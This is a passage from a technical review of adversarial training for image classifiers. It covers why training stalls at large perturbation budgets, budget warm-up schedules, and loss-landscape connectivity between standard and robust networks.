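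Liu and colleagues also state that in a long run of stochastic gradient descent, the probability that the gradient is longer than γεL_θx is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4). The last step of their proof gives a weaker bound, 4/(γ − 2)², which is 25% instead of 14% for γ = 6. Both are upper bounds, so they allow large gradients late in training but do not prove that they occur.

### What happens early and late in training

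Liu and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through its first 2,000 weight updates at several budgets. At larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their starting point, and the share of attacked training images that the network got wrong fell more slowly. MNIST networks showed the same pattern in their first 500 updates.

The linear case suggests a reason, though Liu and colleagues do not give it. The output layer is a linear classifier on the features from the hidden layers. If the attacker can make the average features of all the classes coincide, the best output layer for those features gives the same output for every input, so training does not push its weights to grow. The hidden layers could learn features whose class averages are harder to bring together, but their gradient passes through the output weights, so they hardly change while those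 weights are tiny.

The plateau isn't always permanent, since the ResNet-18 did eventually learn at 8/255. The delay that Ngnawé and colleagues saw at the start of robust fine-tuning looks similar, and it also grew longer as the budget increased.

The pattern reverses in the last 2,000 updates. The gradients were almost zero in standard training, but in adversarial training they were larger at larger budgets. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights were still bouncing around. But a larger budget also leaves more training images with a high loss, so each batch has a sizeable gradient even near a smooth minimum, where the gradients of different batches point in different directions. Measuring the gradient over the whole training set would show which explanation is right.

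The sharpness of a minimum can be measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalues give the curvature in the most curved directions. At the final minima, the top 20 eigenvalues increased with the budget on both datasets, even after correction for differences in the overall size of the loss.

Another possible cause of this is that attacked examples lie closer to the decision boundary, which makes the loss more curved even without abrupt switches. In logistic regression, an example's contribution to the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. If an attack lowers the margin from 3 to 1, this factor rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Liu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for robustly separable data, with the size of the weights held fixed.

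Sharpness helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so a rate that suits standard training can be too high at a large budget. On MNIST, a low learning rate made training work at a constant budget of 0.4.

### Layers that stop responding

An inactive ReLU unit outputs zero, and a perturbation can't change that output unless it makes the unit's input positive. Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training therefore favours inactive units. A few of them do no harm, but training fails if a whole layer becomes inactive on all the training images. The later layers then receive the same input for every image, so the network makes the same prediction for all of them. The earlier layers receive no gradient, so they stop learning.

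Once a layer is dead, lowering the budget would not help, because the gradient is zero with or without an attack. A dead layer is therefore much worse than a plateau, where a small gradient remains. Layers usually died in narrow networks, which have fewer units to lose, when the budget was large. This fits the result that a constant budget of 0.4 failed for narrow LeNets while a rising one worked.

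Dead layers are a less convincing explanation for ResNets, because their skip connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers and can preserve the signal. Shaeiri and colleagues also saw training fail with ResNets. Counting the inactive units in those runs would show whether a dead layer or a plateau caused the failures.

### Raising the budget during training

Liu and colleagues recommend warming up the budget, which means starting at zero and increasing it as training goes on. With d for the current epoch and D for the length of the training period, their two schedules are

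$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=\varepsilon_{\max}\frac{d}{D},\qquad \varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

The linear and cosine schedules both cap the budget at the target. Because ε_max is larger than the target, the budget reaches the target partway through training and then stays constant. On MNIST, where the target is 0.4, the linear schedule uses ε_max = 0.8 and reaches the target at epoch 50 of 100. The cosine schedule uses ε_max = 0.6 and reaches it around epoch 61.

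On MNIST, warm-up mainly widened the range of learning rates that worked. It sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones. At the best rate for a constant budget, it improved robust accuracy only by the small amount described earlier.

The periodic schedule, which they tested on CIFAR-10, restarts both the budget and the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. They save the network at the end of each of the three periods and combine the networks' predictions. This changes both the schedule and the number of networks, but the two effects can be separated in their results. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoPGD at 8/255.

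| Network and budget | One network | Three networks combined |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, constant | 71.8% / 41.8% | 71.7% / 44.6% |
| VGG, linear warm-up | 76.4% / 42.3% | 78.1% / 45.7% |
| ResNet-18, constant | 81.4% / 42.7% | 79.0% / 49.7% |
| ResNet-18, linear warm-up | 81.5% / 44.3% | 79.7% / 50.3% |

For the ResNet-18, restarting and combining networks added seven points of robust accuracy without warm-up. Warm-up added 1.6 points to a single network and 0.6 to the combination, so most of the improvement did not come from the budget schedule. For VGG, warm-up mainly improved clean accuracy, by nearly five points for a single network.

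Stopping training earlier might have achieved much of the seven-point gain without combining networks. Robust accuracy on test images often falls when adversarial training goes on for too long, and the combination includes networks from epochs 100 and 150. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a single ResNet-18 for 110 epochs and kept the version from its best epoch. It reached 53.58% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, compared with 51.40% for the three combined networks with linear warm-up. The comparison isn't exact, because the single network was apparently twice as wide.

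### Later tests of warm-up

Pang and colleagues also tested warm-up on CIFAR-10, raising the budget from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48%, respectively, compared with 48.51% at a constant budget. A slightly different weight decay, however, could change robust accuracy by more than seven points. Their warm-up was much shorter than Liu and colleagues', which took half of the training, but it was long enough to get past a difficult start if there had been one.

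Warming up the budget gave mixed results for vision transformers. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained a small transformer on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255. With a constant budget, it learned poorly in the first few epochs. A 20-epoch warm-up raised clean accuracy from 48.46% to 56.10% and robust accuracy from 30.48% to 34.88%. With a larger transformer and all 1,000 classes, a 10-epoch warm-up added only 0.66 points of robust accuracy. Weaker data augmentation then added 9.42 points, and a larger weight decay added another 3.00.

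In the same study, a ConvNeXt trained with heavy data augmentation collapsed to 0.08% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. It also failed with warm-up. It reached 44.44% robust accuracy when Debenedetti and colleagues combined warm-up with weaker augmentation and a larger weight decay. A collapse at 4/255 can therefore have causes other than the size or timing of the budget.

These tests all used ordinary budgets. Warm-up has helped much more where training at a constant budget fails altogether, as with the narrow LeNets at 0.4 and with CIFAR-10 at 24/255 in the *MMA Training* experiments. On CIFAR-10, the budget where this happens seems to be higher than 16/255. *SORA* (2026) compares four methods at 16/255 that train with attacks that take little compute. Two of them reached 61.2% and 67.7% clean accuracy, with 29.2% and 27.1% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. The other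 two kept at least 74% clean accuracy but had 8.9% and 0.0% robust accuracy. They weren't stuck on a plateau, because they had learned the task without becoming robust.

### Would a standard start get stuck too?

A linear model cannot get stuck because of its starting weights, since its adversarial loss is convex. For any fixed perturbation, the loss is a convex function of the weights. The adversarial loss is the maximum of these functions over the allowed perturbations, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) states that the adversarial loss is convex for any model whose ordinary loss is convex, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* relies on the same property.

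Any real trap must therefore come from the hidden layers, which make the loss non-convex, but they do not always create one. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network from random weights reaches a low adversarial loss on the training set if the network is wide enough and the training examples are well separated.

Liu and colleagues began their runs from random weights, so extending their results to standard-trained weights is an inference. A random network begins on the plateau, with a loss near log K, while a standard-trained network under a large budget begins with a loss far above that, because the attack makes it confidently wrong.

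The fastest way down from there may be to shrink the outputs. Suppose that an attack on a ten-class network puts one wrong class 12 points ahead of the right class, and that the other eight classes are level with the right one. These made-up numbers show what happens if all the scores shrink in proportion:

| Scores multiplied by | Loss on the attacked image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 |
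| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2.3 |

In this example, the loss falls by almost ten even though the network has learned nothing new. Smaller scores lower the loss on every image that the network confidently misclassifies under attack, so the gradients from those images all favor shrinking the scores. A new robust feature may help with only some of the images, and the attack can change in response to it. The network's scores could therefore shrink before it learns robust features, leaving it on the same plateau as a randomly initialized network. A high learning rate would increase this risk, because large early steps could also make many units inactive.

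Adversarial training can succeed even when the starting network gets most attacked images wrong. The MNIST network that Shaeiri and colleagues had trained at 0.3 misclassified most attacked images at 0.4, yet a short run at 0.4 made it robust. The proposed mechanism would require that network to have been much less confident in its mistakes than a standard one, or to have had features that still worked at 0.4. Training from standard weights also succeeded on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where attacks fool standard networks on nearly every image. At that budget, training must have found robust features before the outputs shrank too far.

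Some of the fine-tuning results do fit the mechanism. In experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues, a Swin network could still learn when they switched suddenly to the full budget after 5 epochs of clean training, but not when they switched after 12. The network had probably become more confident between epochs 5 and 12, though they did not report this.

The mechanism could be tested directly by comparing the training loss with what shrinking alone can achieve:

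1. Take the standard network before adversarial training and multiply its outputs by a constant. Find the constant that gives the lowest adversarial loss at the large budget. This loss is at most log K, because a constant of zero already gives log K.
2. Train the network at the full budget, and record the adversarial loss and the average spread between its class scores after each update.
3. Compare the two losses. If the training loss falls to the value from step 1 and stays there while the scores shrink, the network has learned nothing beyond lower confidence. If it goes clearly below that value, the network has learned something new.

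A second run could keep the overall size of the scores fixed during the first few epochs. If training succeeds only in that run, the shrinking probably caused the failure.

The same measurements would help detect a different problem, in which the network infers the label from the perturbation, as FGSM-trained networks sometimes do. This could happen because adversarial perturbations are easy to fit for both nearly random and fully trained networks, according to *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022). If it did happen, the network's scores on attacked training images would stay large.

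## Where do robust solutions lie in weight space?

Training can get stuck even when good weights exist, so it matters where those weights lie relative to the start. One fact about their location is certain. Weights that withstand a budget also withstand every smaller one, because a smaller budget gives the attacker fewer perturbations to choose from. If ρ_ε is the adversarial loss at budget ε, then for any weights θ

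$$\rho_{\varepsilon_1}(\theta)\ \le\ \rho_{\varepsilon_2}(\theta)\qquad\text{whenever } \varepsilon_1\le\varepsilon_2$$

Weights count as a solution for ε if ρ_ε stays below some fixed, acceptable level of loss. Every solution for 0.4 is then also a solution for 0.3, for 0.1 and for clean images. The solution sets are nested and can only shrink as the budget grows.

This nesting follows from the definition, so it holds for any model. Liu and colleagues state it for linear classifiers and say that their conclusions about linear models do not hold for deep networks, which is too cautious in this case. A linear classifier's solution set is also convex, so every point on the straight line between two robust solutions, including their average, is robust too. Convexity fails for even a tiny ReLU network. In the earlier two-unit example, the original and swapped weights compute the same function,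 but their average is all zeros, which gives a constant output.

The nesting holds only if the acceptable level stays the same. A network trained for a large perturbation budget may fail to meet a stricter level at a smaller budget, as Shaeiri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained for 32/255 does at 8/255.

The solution sets can be nested without being connected. Suppose a model has one weight, and the solutions for a small budget are the values from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, while those for a larger budget are the values from 3.4 to 3.6. A run that has settled at 0.5 has solved the small budget, but to solve the larger one it must cross the values between 1 and 3, which solve neither. Nesting also does not determine the loss outside the sets. Standard-trained weights lie far outside the solution set for a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, and whether gradient descent can reach the set from there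 depends on the loss in between.

### The loss along a straight line

Shaeiri and colleagues examined that ground by plotting the adversarial loss along the straight line from a run's starting weights θ₀ to its final weights θ₁:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

They did this only on MNIST. For random starts, they computed the loss at 200 points on the line, using one batch of 512 training images. The curve was convex for standard training and for small budgets, but became non-convex as the budget grew to 0.4. From a robust start at 0.3, the curve for 0.4 was close to convex, and it looked even more convex when they computed the loss with a more exact attack. They concluded that gradient descent can easily reach good weights from a robust start but perhaps not from a random one.

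The plots are weak evidence for this. Training at 0.4 from random weights failed in this setup, and the final weights in that plot presumably come from the failed run. The line would then connect a random network to a useless one, rather than to a robust solution.

A non-convex curve doesn't mean that the loss rises along the line, since a loss that stays flat for a while and then drops is also non-convex. Even if the loss does rise, gradient descent isn't confined to the line, and with this many weights there may be a path around the rise. A nearly convex curve is to be expected on a short line that ends near a minimum, because most smooth functions are roughly bowl-shaped close to a minimum. The robust start had five epochs at the new budget and the random start had thirty, so the robust start's line is probably much shorter, though Shaeiri and colleagues do not give the lengths.

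Another plot shows the loss along the same line from the robust start, but computed at the original budget of 0.3. The loss stays low all the way and even falls slightly. It had to be low at both ends, since the starting network had been trained at 0.3 and the network at the other end withstands 0.4. The new finding is that the loss is also low in between, so no region of high loss separates the two networks along this line.

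They show no such plot for training that starts from standard weights. The most useful one would run from fully trained standard weights to the weights reached from them by adversarial training, with the budget raised gradually to 0.4. Computing the loss along that path at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would show whether a hill appears, and at which budget.

### Paths between trained networks

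Shaeiri and colleagues took their result as a sign of mode connectivity, which means that a path of low loss joins two trained networks. The path may be curved. Linear mode connectivity is the stricter case in which the straight line works. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual measure, the loss barrier between networks A and B:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

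This assumes that the two networks have about the same loss. When L is the adversarial loss, a standard network has a higher loss than a robust one. If the standard network has a loss of 10 and the robust one a loss of 1, the formula gives a barrier of at least 4.5 even if the loss falls steadily from one to the other. For such pairs it makes more sense to check whether the loss between the networks rises above the higher of their two losses.

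To find a curved path, researchers usually pick a family of curves and train the curve itself. The simplest common choice has one adjustable set of weights θ in the middle:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2\,\theta_B$$

Each training step picks a random t between 0 and 1, computes the loss of the network φ(t), and adjusts θ to lower it. Networks that start from different random weights and are trained on clean images are usually easy to connect this way.

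Liu and colleagues searched for flat paths between separately trained robust networks by minimising the adversarial loss along a curve connecting them. The curve had one adjustable set of weights on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. At small perturbation budgets the loss stayed flat along the curve, as in standard training, but at larger budgets it rose between the ends. They report these results only as plots. The failed search at larger budgets doesn't prove that no flat path exists, since a more flexible curve might have stayed flat.

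In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Zhao, Chen and colleagues also connected standard networks to robust ones with paths through weight space. They used VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained some paths on clean images and others on attacked images, then measured the adversarial loss along each.

| Ends of the path | Path trained on clean images | Path trained on attacked images |
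|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | Hill | No hill |
| Standard and robust | Higher hill | Hill |
| Two robust networks | Higher hill | No hill |

The clean loss had no barrier on any of the paths trained on clean images. A path between two robust networks can therefore stay inside the large set of weights that do well on clean images but leave the smaller robust set nested within it. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) reports a similar problem between a network trained against attacks limited in how much they change each pixel and one trained against attacks limited in the overall length of the change. The ordinary path search found no path that was highly robust to both kinds of attack, so the paper's method trains the path on attacked images instead.

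On the clean-trained paths, the adversarial loss rose and fell together with the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the image. Zhao and colleagues offer a proof of this link, but it assumes that the clean loss is constant along the path and then differentiates that assumption with respect to the image. This step is valid only if the loss is constant along the path for every nearby image, including attacked ones, in which case the adversarial loss would be constant too. The measured correlation doesn't depend on the proof.

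Zhao and colleagues found no rise in loss along a curve connecting two robust networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255, while Liu and colleagues found that the loss along such curves became less flat as the budget grew. These results may differ only in degree, since both groups judged flatness from plots and they used different networks and curves.

### How much does the hill between standard and robust networks mean?

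Zhao and colleagues conclude that a loss barrier always separates standard from robust networks. There is a simple way to check how high such a barrier can be. With K classes, the following path joins any two networks of the same design:

1. Shrink the first network's output layer steadily to zero. For fixed hidden layers, the adversarial loss is a convex function of the shrinking factor, so it never exceeds the higher of its starting value and log K.
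2. While the output layer is zero, change the hidden layers into those of the second network. The output doesn't depend on the image, so the loss stays at log K.
3. Grow the second network's output layer from zero to its full size. The same convexity keeps the loss at or below the higher of log K and the second network's own loss.

Attacks at 8/255 make a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently wrong on almost every image, so its adversarial loss is almost certainly well above log K. In that case, there is a path from the standard network to any robust network along which the adversarial loss never exceeds its starting value. If the peak in loss that Zhao and colleagues found is higher than the standard network's loss, it comes from the kind of curve they searched.

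A path like this connects any two networks, but it does not help training because it crosses the plateau of constant classifiers, where runs get stuck. For training, it matters whether there is also a path whose loss stays well below log K, and whether gradient descent finds it.

At a perturbation size of 8/255, training can follow a path through weight space from standard weights to robust ones. Jeddi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 in ten epochs. Their runs could end at whichever robust network was easiest to reach, whereas Zhao and colleagues fixed the endpoint of their path in advance.

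Their own results are also in tension with the idea of a universal barrier. They describe the attack-trained path between two standard networks as robust. If the middle of that path is robust, its first half connects a standard network to a robust one without a barrier. If the middle is not robust, the path is flat only because the adversarial loss is high everywhere along it, so the lack of a barrier there is little evidence either way.

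Zhao and colleagues also take the hill as geometric evidence that making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy. That drop is measured on the trained networks themselves, though, and would be the same whether or not a hill lay between them.

### One run continued, or two runs apart

Shaeiri and colleagues' low-loss line doesn't contradict the hills in the loss that the other two groups found. Shaeiri and colleagues got their network for 0.4 by continuing to train their network for 0.3, while the other two groups connected networks that were trained separately, starting from different random weights.

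In standard training this difference matters a great deal. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight-line connections typically require either sharing an early part of training or reordering one network's units to match the other's. Without either, the midpoint of the line often has a very high loss. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) trained several copies of a network on the same data, in the same order up to some epoch and in different orders after that. If the copies separated late enough, straight lines of low loss connected them at the end of training, though the shared part could be short compared with the whole run. Shaeiri and colleagues' two networks shared all thirty epochs at 0.3, so one would expect a low-loss line between them.

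Low-loss straight lines are also easier to find on MNIST. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that a straight line often has low loss in simple cases such as a LeNet on MNIST. The paper also notes that a well-known path between two ImageNet networks joined copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model, which are easier to connect than independently trained networks. Repeating Shaeiri and colleagues' plot on CIFAR-10, from 8/255 to 16/255, would be a harder test.

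So their plot supports only the claim that a short run at a higher budget stays close to where it began. It doesn't show that all robust solutions form one region. The hills between separately trained networks don't show that there are many regions either, because much of the distance between such networks may come from the order of their units. To remove that part of the distance, one could reorder the units of one robust network to match another, then measure the adversarial loss on the straight line between them.

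Recent work on aligned networks has tested robustness to random noise, a much weaker test than an adversarial attack. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) matches the units of transformers. When a straight-line connection exists, the matched model classifies 22.46% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise, versus 17.97% for the original. Without such a connection, matching makes the model much worse, even on clean images.

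A low-loss path can also be hard for training to follow. *Entropic Confinement* found that the curvature along its low-loss lines rises away from the ends. Noise in gradient descent then tends to push the weights back towards the flatter ends, even though the loss is nearly level. These measurements are from standard training, but minima get sharper as the perturbation budget grows, so the effect could be stronger in adversarial training.

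### The features near a set of weights

Another way to locate robust solutions is to ask what a network could do if its weights moved only slightly. For a small change Δ in the weights, the output is approximately

$$f(\theta+\Delta,\,x)\ \approx\ f(\theta,x)+\Delta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x)$$

This is a linear model in Δ. The gradient ∇_θ f(θ, x) acts as a long list of features of the image x, and the tangent kernel records how similar two images are in those features:

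$$k_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x')$$

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its kernel, so kernels are easier to compare between networks than weights are. If the kernel stops changing during training, the network's features are fixed and it is only learning how to combine them, which researchers call lazy training.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tracked the neural tangent kernel of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly with a perturbation size of 4/255. The kernel neared its final form within about 30 epochs in both standard and adversarial training, but the final kernels differed. This difference is the best direct support for Shaeiri and colleagues' view that the two kinds of weights differ in more than appearance.

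In one run, Loo and colleagues trained a network on clean images for 50 epochs and then on adversarial ones for another 50. After the switch, the kernel moved away from its standard form, but this burst of change was small compared with the one at the start of training. They infer that the standard kernel is closer to the adversarial one than to the kernel of a random network. The size of the burst is only indirect evidence, because the speed of change also depends on the learning rate. If they are right, standard training covers most of the distance to robust features, at least at this budget. Allen-Zhu and Li reached a similar view from the angles between weights.

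They also tested how much robustness each set of features can provide. They froze the features of a trained network, subtracted its output to remove its original predictions, and trained the linear model in Δ on clean images only. The table gives accuracy under attack at 4/255.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on features from standard training | 41.4% | 14.2% |
| Linear model on features from adversarial training | 55.5% | 27.4% |
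| Adversarially trained network itself | 51.8% | 24.4% |

A standard network has almost no robust accuracy, yet its final features supported 41.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, though this figure varied by about ten points between runs. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network itself is fragile because it fitted most of the data early in training, when its features were still poor. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) reports that robust features tend to belong to the kernel's largest eigenvalues, so networks learn them early. The two accounts differ on when robust features are learned, but both imply that a standard network already has some.

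Loo and colleagues also report that adversarial training works on frozen features from standard training, with a fixed kernel reaching 76.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Since the model is linear in the weight change Δ, training cannot get trapped in a poor minimum. But the 76.1% needs checking with an attack that doesn't use gradients, because it was measured with PGD and is 24 points above their ordinary adversarial training at the same budget. The result also applies to the linear model, and adding the same Δ to the real network's weights would give a robust network only if Δ were small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

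The kernel may not settle as early as these runs suggest. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us* also reports that the kernel becomes lazy much sooner in adversarial training, but *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), which tracked 200 epochs of training, argues that it can keep changing after the early stage. If so, starting from robust weights may save less training than it would if the kernel froze early.

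### Separate regions, a barrier, or a route through smaller budgets?

At ordinary perturbation budgets, adversarial training that starts from standard weights can reach robust ones, so the two do not lie in separate regions with no usable route between them. Separate regions are also unlikely at a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, where training succeeded with a schedule that raised the budget from zero, although that network had not finished standard training when the budget began to rise.

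The standard and robust solutions might instead share one region with a barrier inside it. This fits the sudden switches to adversarial training that failed, including Ngnawé and colleagues' Swin on Cars, where gradually increasing the perturbation size from the same point in training succeeded. The barrier could be a plateau rather than a hill, because the network's outputs may shrink until it gives the same output for every input. A plot of the loss along a line could miss this, because whether training reaches the plateau depends on the gradient's initial direction.

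The third possibility, that solutions for a large budget can be reached only through solutions for smaller ones, is too strong, since Liu and colleagues' LeNet learned at a constant 0.4 from random weights. Such a route is still plausible because the solution sets are nested. If the set shrinks smoothly as the budget grows, a network inside the set for 0.30 needs only a small change in its weights to get inside the set for 0.31. In the linear example, the best weights did change gradually with the budget.

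The MNIST results fit best with a single region of weight space that training reaches more reliably through intermediate perturbation budgets. The evidence for CIFAR-10 at 24/255 is weaker, because the comparison of gradual and constant budgets used only one training method and didn't include a start from fully trained standard weights.

A gradual schedule could also lead a run into a part of the solution set that disappears at a larger budget, as in the one-weight example. The training loss would then jump, which Shaeiri and colleagues treat as the signal to stop, even though good weights still existed elsewhere. Running the schedule from several starting points would show why the loss jumps. If every run jumps at the same budget, the limit probably comes from the data or the size of the network. If the jumps come at different budgets, some runs have entered a part of the solution set that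 disappears while other parts remain.
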